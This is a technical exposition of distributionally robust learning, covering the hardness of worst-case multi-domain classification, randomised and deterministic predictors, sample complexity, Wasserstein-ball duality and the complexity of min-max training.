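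The proof starts from a colouring problem called *discrepancy minimisation*. The input is an $n \times n$ matrix $A$ of zeros and ones. Each column represents a point, and each row represents the group of points where it has a 1. The task is to colour each point $+1$ or $-1$ so that the two colours are as evenly balanced as possible in each group. If the vector $z$ lists the colours, the imbalance in group $i$ is $|(Az)_i|$.

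Charikar, Newman and Nikolov proved in 2011 that even a coarse version of this problem is NP-hard. For some constant $c > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish matrices where some colouring splits every row evenly from matrices where every colouring leaves some row with an imbalance of at least $c\sqrt{n}$.

Larsen and colleagues turn the colours into labels. If row $i$ contains $m_i$ ones, it yields two domains, $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$. Both draw one of the row's $m_i$ points uniformly at random, but $D_i^+$ always gives it the label $+1$ and $D_i^-$ always gives it $-1$. A classifier $f$ errs on $D_i^+$ wherever it predicts $-1$ and on $D_i^-$ wherever it predicts $+1$, so its two error rates add up to 1. The larger of them is

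$$\max\{R_{D_i^+}(f),\, R_{D_i^-}(f)\} = \frac12 + \frac{|(Az)_i|}{2m_i},$$

where $z$ now lists the labels that $f$ gives to the $n$ points. The worst-case error over all $2n$ domains is therefore at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 exactly when $f$ splits every row evenly.

A small instance has three points and the rows 110, 011 and 101, one for each pair of points. With only two labels, any classifier must give the same label to some pair of points. One of the rows picks out that pair, so the classifier is wrong every time on one of that row's domains. The table shows this for the classifier that labels the points $+1, +1, -1$.

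| Row | Points in the row | Error when the true labels are $+1$ | Error when the true labels are $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | first and second | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | second and third | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 101 | first and third | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All eight deterministic classifiers have a worst-case error of 1. A predictor that tosses a fair coin for each label has an expected error of 1/2 on all six domains.

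When all the domains have equal weight, every classifier has an average error of 1/2, because the errors on $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ add up to 1. The average error is therefore no use for choosing a classifier. Other weightings are also easy to handle, because the learner can pick the label with more total weight separately for each point. Minimising the maximum error doesn't allow these separate choices, because relabelling one point changes the balance of every row that contains it.

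### What the theorem covers

The three-point instance shows a gap between deterministic and randomised predictors, but it is not computationally hard because there are only eight classifiers to check. That number doubles with each added point, and the theorem concerns what happens as the instances grow.

The theorem uses three terms. A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible labelling of them, and its *VC dimension* $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, answering correctly with probability at least 2/3 on each input. Researchers expect BPP to contain no NP-hard problems.

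Assume that BPP ≠ NP, and let $n = \min\{d, k, 1/\varepsilon\}$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be any class of VC dimension $d$ for which one can find $n$ shattered points in polynomial time. Consider any learning algorithm that, for every list of $k$ domains, outputs with probability at least 2/3 a deterministic classifier $f$ satisfying

$$\max_i R_{D_i}(f) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max_i R_{D_i}(h) + \varepsilon.$$

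Then either the training time or the time that $f$ takes to label an input grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. If the theorem counted only training time, an algorithm could avoid this bound by postponing the hard computation until it has to label an input.

The result holds even when ERM over $\mathcal{H}$ is efficient and the algorithm knows the domains. It also holds when the classifier $f$ is allowed to lie outside $\mathcal{H}$, so combining several members of the class does not avoid the difficulty. The condition on shattered points is mild, and linear classifiers satisfy it.

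The proof uses the learner to solve the colouring problem. If an even colouring exists, some member of $\mathcal{H}$ has worst-case error 1/2, because the class shatters the points. If every colouring has an imbalance of at least $c\sqrt{n}$, every classifier has worst-case error at least $1/2 + c/(2\sqrt{n})$, because no row contains more than $n$ points. A learner that gets within less than $c/(2\sqrt{n})$ of the lowest possible worst-case error would therefore distinguish the two cases.

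The gap shrinks as $n$ grows, which limits the theorem's practical force. Suppose every row contains all or nearly all of 1,000 points. If we toss a coin once for each point and keep the results, the worst-case error is at most about 56% with probability at least 1/2. The hard part is finding out whether 50% is possible. The theorem also requires $k$, $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ all to grow, so it doesn't establish how hard the problem is for a handful of hospitals.

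An optimal error of 50% is unrealistic, but the construction extends to lower values. Larsen and colleagues add an easy point labelled $+1$ in every domain. If this point makes up 90% of each domain, the best possible worst-case error falls from 50% to about 5%. At the same accuracy $\varepsilon$, the construction then rules out efficient algorithms only for smaller matrices, with $n$ at most of order $(0.05/\varepsilon)^2$. When the best possible worst-case error is zero, efficient algorithms can find a deterministic classifier.

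### Reductions from set packing and set cover

Chen, Lucier and colleagues showed in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) that minimising the worst case over a finite list can be NP-hard even when minimising the average is easy. Their solutions are sets of items rather than classifiers, and a list of loss functions replaces the domains.

One of their proofs starts from *set packing*, the problem of deciding whether a collection of sets over $m$ elements contains $s$ sets that are pairwise disjoint. Each element becomes a loss function, and each set becomes an item. A solution consists of $s$ items, and its loss is the sum of their losses. An item has loss $2/m$ under the elements in its set and $1/(sm)$ under the others. If the $s$ chosen sets are disjoint, the solution's loss is below $3/m$ under every element, but if two of them share an element, its loss under that element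 is at least $4/m$. Finding a solution whose worst-case loss is within $1/m$ of the best possible would therefore settle whether a packing exists.

To make the average problem easy, Chen and colleagues add $s$ decoy items for every element. Each decoy has loss $1/s$ under its own element and zero under all others. For any weighting of the losses, the best choice is the $s$ decoys of the element with the least weight. But the proof takes $s$ smaller than $m/4$, so even a single decoy has a worst-case loss above $4/m$. Decoys therefore don't help with the worst-case problem, which remains as hard as set packing.

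A similar reduction uses rewards instead of losses and starts from *set cover*, where the chosen sets must together contain every element. If a cover of $s$ sets exists, choosing the corresponding items makes the smallest reward positive. If there is no cover even with about $s \log m$ sets, the smallest reward is zero for every choice of that many items. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case reward, even if it can choose more items by a logarithmic factor.

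These reductions rely on the requirement that the solution be a set of limited size. In many learning problems, one can relax such a requirement by averaging predictions. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared loss and cross-entropy are, averaging the outputs of several predictors gives a single deterministic predictor whose loss on each domain is at most their average loss there. In the three-point example, always predicting a probability of 1/2 for the label $+1$ gives a squared loss of 1/4 on all six domains.

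Larsen and colleagues' reduction applies when the output must be a yes-or-no label. A hospital that needs only a risk score can use the averaged prediction, but the problem is hard again if the hospital must use the score to decide whether to treat.

### Randomised predictors from a repeated game

If the predictor may be random, a simple algorithm solves the worst-case problem using only an ERM oracle. This oracle is a procedure that returns the best predictor for a given weighting of the domains. Chen and colleagues describe the algorithm as a repeated game between a learner and an opponent who chooses the weights. In each of $T$ rounds, the oracle finds the best predictor $f_t$ for the current weights, and the exponential update from group DRO then raises the weights of domains where $f_t$ has a high loss. The algorithm outputs a random choice among $f_1, \dots, f_T$.

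Let $\tau$ be the smallest worst-case risk that any randomised predictor can achieve, let $w_{t,i}$ be the weight of domain $i$ in round $t$, and let losses lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee follows from two inequalities:

$$\max_i \frac1T \sum_{t} R_{D_i}(f_t) - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{T}} \;\le\; \frac1T \sum_{t}\sum_i w_{t,i}\, R_{D_i}(f_t) \;\le\; \tau.$$

The left one is a standard property of the exponential update. Over many rounds, the changing weights do almost as well for the opponent as putting all the weight on the worst domain from the start. The right one holds because $f_t$ is the best predictor for the weights in round $t$, and the best randomised predictor has a weighted average risk of at most $\tau$. The expected risk of the output on its worst domain is therefore within $\sqrt{2\ln k/T}$ of the optimum. With six domains, 1,434 rounds bring it within 0.05.

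On the three-point example, all classifiers tie in the first round. If the oracle returns the classifier that always predicts $+1$, the weights shift towards the domains with labels $-1$, and the oracle next returns the classifier that always predicts $-1$. The weights are then equal again. If the oracle breaks every tie in the same way, the two classifiers alternate, and a random choice between them has an expected error of 1/2 on every domain.

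Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used four corruption sets, each containing four versions of every image. One set, for instance, changed the background and another shrank the digits. They trained 50 neural networks per run. The oracle was ordinary network training, which is not guaranteed to find the best network. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on the worst version. "Sampled" training applies one randomly drawn corruption to each image, and "combined" training uses the weighted loss over all four versions.

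| Corruption set | Sampled, equal weights | Sampled, updated weights | Combined, updated weights | Combined, averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2.06 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrink | 1.74 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Pixel | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 1.46 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 0.33 |

The first three columns give the expected loss of a network drawn at random from the 50. The difference between the first two is the effect of the changing weights, which lower the loss by a third for the backgrounds but hardly at all for the pixel noise. Averaging the predictions of the 50 networks lowers the loss much more. Averaging often lowers cross-entropy whatever the training objective, so the last column is weaker evidence for the worst-case weights than for using an ensemble.

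### The number of samples

In *multi-distribution learning*, the learner has to draw examples from the domains and aims for a predictor whose largest risk over $k$ domains is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable in a class of VC dimension $d$. Learning a single domain takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so learning each domain separately takes about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ in total.

Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, asked whether the number of samples needed could be close to $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ instead. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, matched this rate up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $k/\varepsilon$, but with an algorithm that can take exponential time. At about the same time, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution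 Learning*, matched it up to logarithmic factors, using only an ERM oracle. Their algorithm again outputs a random choice among the classifiers from a repeated game.

The saving depends on choosing where to sample during training. Zhang and colleagues reuse old examples and draw new ones from a domain only when its weight has grown enough to require them. The number needed to train the classifiers is then proportional to

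$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{t}\, w_{t,i}.$$

This sum would be close to $k$ if every domain in turn received almost all the weight. The main step of the proof shows that the weights move too slowly for this, so the sum grows only as a power of logarithms. Awasthi and colleagues note that a learner whose datasets are collected in advance needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ samples. So a consortium of hospitals benefits only if it can decide during training which hospital should label more scans. The *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) considers an intermediate case, in which the learner collects data in a limited number of rounds.

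For $d = 100$, $k = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the expression $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ equals 60,000 and $dk/\varepsilon^2$ equals 2,000,000. These figures show how the number of examples scales, not how many would be needed in practice. With the constants in the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues and a failure probability of 5%, the same case would require about 55 million rounds, each with at least one new example from every domain.

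Randomisation also affects how many samples are needed. Zhang and colleagues construct problems in which any algorithm that must return a single deterministic member of the class needs at least on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples. This lower bound holds even with unlimited computing time. Unlike the hardness theorem of Larsen and colleagues, it does not cover deterministic predictors outside the class, such as majority votes.

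Cleaner labels do not necessarily reduce the number of examples needed to learn across several domains. For a single domain, about $1/\varepsilon$ examples can suffice instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the label noise stays below a fixed level. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) show in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that, under such noise, learning over $k$ domains still takes on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples unless the learner treats each domain separately. The extra examples are needed to certify that a classifier is close to optimal.

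### Deploying a single model

A guarantee on the expected error of a randomly drawn classifier is of limited use to someone who has to deploy a single model. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) point out in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that randomness can make stochastic classifiers problematic in practice. If the system draws a new classifier for every request, a patient whose record has not changed may receive a different answer on a second visit.

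Drawing one classifier at the start and keeping it avoids this inconsistency but can lose the guarantee. Larsen and colleagues give an example with $k$ inputs and $k$ classifiers, in which classifier $i$ is wrong only on input $i$ and domain $i$ contains only that input. With ten domains, choosing a classifier at random for each request gives an expected error of 10% on every domain, but keeping any one classifier gives an error of 100% on one domain. In general, if the best worst-case error is OPT, a single draw has a worst-case error of at most $2k(\mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon)$ with probability at least 1/2. For ten domains and an OPT of 5%, this bound is at least 100%.

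A majority vote over the classifiers is much safer. Wherever the vote is wrong, at least half of the classifiers are wrong, so its error on each domain is at most twice the expected error of a randomly drawn classifier. With an OPT of 5%, the bound is about 10%, however many domains there are. In the example with ten classifiers, the vote makes no errors. The vote's error reaches the full factor of two in the three-point instance, where the expected error is 1/2 and the vote, like any deterministic classifier, has a worst-case error of 1.

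The majority vote may lie outside the original class, which matters if the class was chosen for its simplicity. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) study a related goal for unseen domains, where the number of examples needed generally grows as $dk$. They find that it need only grow as $d + k$ if the class contains every majority vote of its members and the permitted error is more than twice that of the best common classifier.

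If the domain of each request is known, the system can instead use a different classifier for each domain, and nobody has to settle conflicts between labels. Awasthi and colleagues show that this "personalised" version needs about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. It makes no errors in the three-point example.

### When the domains agree on the labels

The hardness proof needs domains that give the same input different labels. Larsen and colleagues therefore consider *label-consistent* domains, which satisfy

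$$P_{D_i}(y \mid x) = P_{D_j}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and } x.$$

If the domains are hospitals, the covariate-shift assumption means that they may see different mixes of patients, but patients with the same record must have the same probability of disease at every hospital on the list. The assumption fails if two hospitals diagnose the disease by different criteria, or if the record omits something relevant that differs between them.

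For label-consistent domains and a finite set of possible inputs, an efficient algorithm converts a randomised predictor into a deterministic one:

1. Run a randomised multi-distribution learner to obtain a distribution $F$ over classifiers.
2. Draw about $1/\varepsilon^2$ further examples from each domain, up to logarithmic factors. Wherever the labels of an input clearly favour one answer, fix that answer permanently.
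3. For every other input, draw a classifier from $F$ independently and keep its label permanently.

The second step is safe because each input's more common label is the same in every domain. The inputs left for the third step are either rare or have nearly evenly divided labels, so a wrong choice on any one of them adds little to the error. Since the choices are independent, their effects largely cancel. A large deviation is unlikely enough on each domain that, with high probability, none of the $k$ domains has one.

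The resulting classifier's worst-case error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class, and the total number of examples remains of order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. A short random hash function can reproduce the choices when needed, so the system does not have to store a separate choice for every possible input.

Later work extends this kind of rounding. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) divides the inputs into cells and uses one random seed per cell, which makes a predictor deterministic without worsening the rate at which the number of examples needed grows. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) adapts this method to subgroups of a single population, which are automatically label-consistent. The set of inputs may be infinite, as long as a computer can order them. However, the algorithm needs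 an oracle that optimises over groups and classifiers jointly, and this joint problem can be NP-hard even when optimising over either one alone takes linear time.

For some goals, a deterministic predictor needs more examples than a randomised one, even with a single population. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) considers predicted probabilities that must match observed frequencies and whose errors must be uncorrelated with each of a list of test functions. When the list is large enough, the deterministic predictor provably needs more examples by a factor that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. In multi-distribution learning with conflicting labels, Larsen and colleagues left open whether a deterministic predictor outside the class could match the $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ rate with unlimited computing time.

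## Wasserstein balls around the training distribution

The domains where a predictor will be used often can't be listed in advance. A hospital may know only that future scans will differ somewhat from the ones it has. The family can then contain every distribution close enough to the training data. Closeness is commonly measured by the Wasserstein distance, which some extensions of group DRO also use.

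### Distance as a transport cost

Let $c(z, z')$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from $z'$ to $z$, where $z = (x, y)$ is an input with its label. A transport plan $M$ specifies how much probability to move between each pair of points so as to turn one distribution into another. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim M}\,[c(Z, Z')],$$

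where $M$ ranges over the joint distributions with marginals $P$ and $Q$. Suppose $Q$ puts half of its probability at 0 and half at 1, $P$ puts half at 0 and half at 3, and the cost is the distance moved. The cheapest plan moves the half at 1 to 3, which costs $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Moving the half at 0 to 3 and the half at 1 to 0 has the same result but costs 2.

Let $\hat P_n$ be the distribution that gives probability $1/n$ to each of $n$ training examples. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat P_n$ is the family of all distributions $P$ with $W_c(P, \hat P_n) \le \rho$. When $\rho = 0$, the family contains only $\hat P_n$, and worst-case training reduces to ERM.

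The ball includes distributions over inputs absent from the training data. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) shows that, with a suitable radius, the ball contains, with any chosen confidence, the distribution that produced the training data. A family that only reweights the training examples cannot contain that distribution when the data are continuous. This guarantee about the ball covers sampling error, but it doesn't help in choosing a radius that would include the distribution at another hospital.

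Many applications let inputs move but assign an infinite transport cost to changing a label. Every distribution in the ball then has the same label frequencies as the training data, so the data distribution of a hospital with a higher rate of disease lies outside the ball at any radius.

### One multiplier and one perturbation per example

The inner maximum now ranges over infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces it to a much smaller problem. Write $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss of the predictor with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$. Every distribution $P$ in the ball is the result of moving the training examples. If $P_i$ describes where the probability of example $z_i$ ends up, the problem is to maximise

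$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_i}[\ell(\theta; z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_i}[c(z, z_i)] \le \rho.$$

The constraint links the examples, because budget spent on moving one is not available for another. A multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$ removes this link by charging a price $\gamma$ for each unit of transport cost. The unspent budget is never negative, so adding $\gamma$ times that amount to the objective cannot lower it:

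$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \le \gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_i}[\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_i)].$$

Each expectation on the right is at most the largest value of the expression in brackets. Call this value

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) = \sup_z\,\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_i)\}.$$

It follows that $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of the $\varphi_\gamma(\theta; z_i)$ is an upper bound on the worst-case risk for every $\gamma$. The smallest of these bounds is exact when $\rho > 0$ and the loss and cost are continuous:

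$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_n)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] = \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_\gamma(\theta; z_i)\right\}.$$

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi give a proof for convex costs in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. There is no duality gap because the expected loss and the expected cost are both linear in the distributions $P_i$, and leaving the examples unmoved satisfies the constraint strictly. The search over distributions therefore reduces to finding one number $\gamma$ and, for each training example, one worst perturbation.

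### Logistic regression and norm penalties

For logistic regression with labels $+1$ and $-1$ and loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, the dual has a closed form. Labels stay fixed, and the Wasserstein distance uses $\|x - x'\|$ to measure how far an input moves. The loss changes by no more than the score $w \cdot x$, which changes by at most $\|w\|_*$ per unit of distance. Here $\|w\|_*$ is the *dual norm* of the weights, which for Euclidean distance is their ordinary length.

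If $\gamma$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, moving an example costs at least as much as it adds to the loss. The worst perturbation is then no perturbation, and $\varphi_\gamma$ equals the original loss. If $\gamma$ is below $\|w\|_*$, the gain from moving an example far enough exceeds the cost without limit, so $\varphi_\gamma$ is infinite. The best multiplier is therefore exactly $\|w\|_*$, and the worst-case risk is

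$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w\cdot x_i}\right) + \rho\,\|w\|_*.$$

With an average loss of 0.40, a radius of 0.1 and a norm of 2, the worst-case risk is $0.40 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.60$. Computing it takes only slightly more work than computing the average loss.

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) introduced Wasserstein balls for logistic regression. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) proves that the worst-case problem is exactly equivalent to norm-penalised logistic regression, and obtains a similar result for support vector machines. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) states that the equivalence holds when inputs can take any real values and changing a label has infinite transport cost. If inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case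 loss but may not equal it.

The equivalence means that analysts who penalise the norm of the weights to prevent overfitting are also minimising the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball whose radius is the strength of the penalty. For this model, a Wasserstein ball therefore gives no more protection than a norm penalty.

### Larger convex problems

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the inner maximum is tractable for a wider class of losses. It equals the optimal value of a finite convex programme whenever the loss is the maximum of $K$ functions that are each concave in the data. Subtracting a convex transport cost from a concave function leaves a concave function, for which every local maximum is global, so one can solve the perturbation problem separately for each of the $K$ functions. If these functions are linear and the cost is the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate,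 the programme is linear.

Such programmes can have very many variables. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, avoid them by treating the inner maximum as a budget allocation problem. Their algorithm solves small subproblems to find how much each example's loss can increase with a given share of the transport budget, then divides the total among the examples. It returns a worst-case distribution on at most $n + 1$ points, because at most one training example has to be split between two destinations. The earlier convex programme could need $Kn$ points.

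Training alternates between finding this distribution and improving the predictor against it, and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. In the paper's experiments, the method was considerably faster than standard solvers. It requires each of the $K$ functions to be convex in the predictor's parameters and concave in the data, which excludes deep networks.

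### Where tractability ends

A deep network's loss is generally not concave in the input, so gradient ascent can stop at a perturbation that is not the worst. The computed $\varphi_\gamma$ is then too small, and the supposed upper bound may lie below the true worst-case risk.

Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max\{0, t\}$. The proof uses an earlier result by Katz and colleagues on *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$".

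To encode this problem in such a network, let each variable be an input that can range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause above, the expression $1 - \max\{0,\ 1 - a - b - (1 - c)\}$ equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Further units can subtract a penalty for inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The highest possible output then equals the number of clauses exactly when some assignment satisfies them all, so finding the worst perturbation would solve 3-SAT.

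A weaker goal is a local solution of the whole training problem, where no small change to the predictor lowers the objective much and no small change to the perturbations raises it much. Approximate local solutions are fairly easy to find in ordinary minimisation, but not in general min-max problems.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) considers smooth functions that are neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising one. Deciding whether an exact global solution exists is NP-hard. Approximate local solutions always exist if the permitted moves are small enough, but finding one is *PPAD*-complete. In a typical PPAD problem, the input is the start of a path in an exponentially large graph of paths and loops, and the task is to find the end of some path. An end always exists, but nobody knows how to find one quickly in general.

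The 2020 hardness proof relied on constraints that tie the two players' choices together. This left open the more natural case in which each player has a separate set of choices, as in worst-case training with a fixed ball. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that this case is also PPAD-hard. Unless PPAD = P, no general algorithm finds local solutions to accuracy $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\varepsilon$.

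Some hardness remains even if each player controls a single number. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, study points that barely move when one player takes a descent step and the other simultaneously takes an ascent step. A deterministic algorithm that can only query the function and its gradient may need on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries to find such a point to accuracy $\varepsilon$, so 100 times more accuracy takes ten times as many queries. Even an algorithm that can inspect the function's program cannot, in general, run in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy unless every problem in CLS, a subclass of PPAD, can be solved efficiently.

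These theorems concern arbitrary smooth functions, so they do not establish that training a particular network over a Wasserstein ball is hard. They also do not cover problems that are concave in the maximising player's variables, such as group DRO. Polynomial-time methods find approximate stationary points of these problems.

### Fixing the multiplier

Sinha and colleagues make the Wasserstein problem concave for the maximising player by changing what the analyst chooses. Instead of fixing the radius and searching for the best multiplier, they fix $\gamma$ and minimise the surrogate

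$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_\gamma(\theta; z_i).$$

Suppose the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and let the cost $c$ be half the squared distance. The loss then has curvature at most $L$ in every direction and the cost has curvature 1, so $\ell - \gamma c$ has curvature at most $L - \gamma$. If $\gamma > L$, this bound is negative, so the function has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly.

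Suppose, in one dimension, that the loss near a training example has slope 1 and constant curvature $L = 3$. The worst perturbation then moves the example by $1/(\gamma - 3)$, which is 0.1 for $\gamma = 13$ and 0.5 for $\gamma = 5$. As $\gamma$ falls towards 3, the perturbation grows without limit, and below 3 the problem is no longer concave. The worst perturbation is therefore easy to compute only when the penalty $\gamma$ on movement is large, which usually means that the method protects only against small shifts.

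The training algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Draw a training example and use gradient ascent to find the input that maximises the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost.
2. Update the network with the gradient of its loss at this perturbed input.

Training takes five to ten times as long as ERM. If $\gamma > L$, the algorithm provably approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for nonconvex stochastic training, up to a fixed error from inexact perturbations. The guarantee excludes ReLU networks because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so no finite $L$ exists. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units.

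### What the certificate guarantees

Fixing $\gamma$ means giving up direct control of the radius, but the dual still yields a bound for any radius. Let $P_0$ be the distribution that produced the training data, and suppose the loss is bounded. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, the following holds for all parameters $\theta$, radii $\rho$ and multipliers $\gamma$ at once:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \le \gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) + \epsilon_n(t).$$

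The term $\epsilon_n(t)$ allows for sampling error. The rest of the bound is tightest at the radius $\hat\rho_n$, the average transport cost of the worst perturbations on the training set. At that radius, it equals the worst-case risk over the ball around the training data.

The certificate bounds the average loss, so the loss on individual inputs may still be high. The sampling term grows with the complexity of the network, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this term may be too large for security-critical uses. They omit it when they plot the certificate. A version for a fixed test set does not need this term, but it covers only shifts of those test examples. All versions require the true value of $\varphi_\gamma$, which gradient ascent reliably finds only where the problem is concave.

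### Experiments on digits and a balancing task

On the MNIST handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues compared their method with ERM and three forms of *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. All five networks classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. Under attacks that altered the test images, their method made the fewest errors and ERM made the most. The perturbation problem was concave for 98% of the training images.

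The method's advantage depended on the perturbations being small. When the researchers halved $\gamma$, the problem was no longer concave for more than 10% of the images, and the methods performed more similarly. Against large attacks, their method could do worse than adversarial training that limits the largest change to any pixel.

A reinforcement-learning experiment comes closer to a change of domain. An agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps. During training, the robust version replaced each resulting state with a nearby, less favourable one. The researchers then doubled the pole's mass, halved its length or multiplied gravity by five. The table shows the mean number of steps over 1,000 trials.

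| Test conditions | Standard agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust agent did much better than an agent trained without any protection under all three harder conditions, and no worse under the original ones. However, the task is small, and this was the only comparison. The result is evidence that training against small perturbations can also help under a structured change, but no certificate covers the new conditions.

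### Worst-case regret over a ball

Minimising regret instead of risk can make the inner problem hard again, even for losses that are easy for Wasserstein DRO. The worst-case regret of $\theta$ over the ball compares it with the best alternative $\beta$ for each distribution:

$$\sup_{P}\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \inf_\beta \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\beta; Z)]\right\} = \sup_{\beta}\ \sup_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z) - \ell(\beta; Z)].$$

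*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) studies losses that are the largest of several linear functions of the parameters and the data. For a fixed $\beta$, the search over $P$ is tractable, but the search over $\beta$ is difficult. The objective is concave in $\beta$ when the perturbed examples are held fixed, but taking the maximum over perturbations can destroy concavity. For instance, the larger of $-\beta^2$ and $-(\beta - 1)^2$ has two separate peaks. The number of such peaks can grow exponentially with the number of examples.

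Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that even deciding whether the worst-case regret of a given predictor is at least 2/3 is NP-hard. They reduce from a version of satisfiability in which exactly one variable in each clause must be true. The result holds when the transport cost is a sum of absolute changes. For the same losses, however, the worst-case risk has an efficient convex formulation.

Worst-case regret is easy to minimise in some cases. If the loss is a quadratic function of the parameters and data together, and strictly convex in the parameters, ERM already minimises worst-case regret at every radius, provided the ball uses a cost based on squared distance or a higher power. Deciding how much of one product to order is also tractable. In Fiechtner and Blanchet's example, a seller buys newspapers for 0.1 each and sells them for 2, with normally distributed demand averaging 100.

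| Rule | Order | Lowest expected profit in the ball | Largest regret in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case risk | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Compared with ERM, minimising worst-case risk raises the lowest expected profit by only 0.21 but increases the largest regret by 2.75. Unsold papers cost little here and lost sales cost a lot, so minimising the largest regret means ordering more.

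For the hard cases, Fiechtner and Blanchet derive a convex upper bound on the worst-case regret. If the parameters and the data are bounded, this bound exceeds the true value by at most twice the ball's radius times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data. It is therefore most useful for small balls.

### Implausible domains inside the ball

Kuhn and colleagues explain that researchers introduced balls around the data partly because families defined by means and variances contain implausible distributions. Wasserstein balls do not fully solve this problem, because they limit the probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. A tiny fraction of the data may therefore move extremely far.

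In the logistic example, moving 0.1% of the data by a distance of 100 uses the whole budget of 0.1. With a norm of 2, this raises the loss of each moved example by about 200 and the average loss from 0.40 to nearly 0.60. If instead every example starts with a loss of 0.40 and moves by 0.1, the average rises only to about 0.47. The norm penalty therefore guards mainly against a few implausibly extreme outliers rather than a modest change in every scan.

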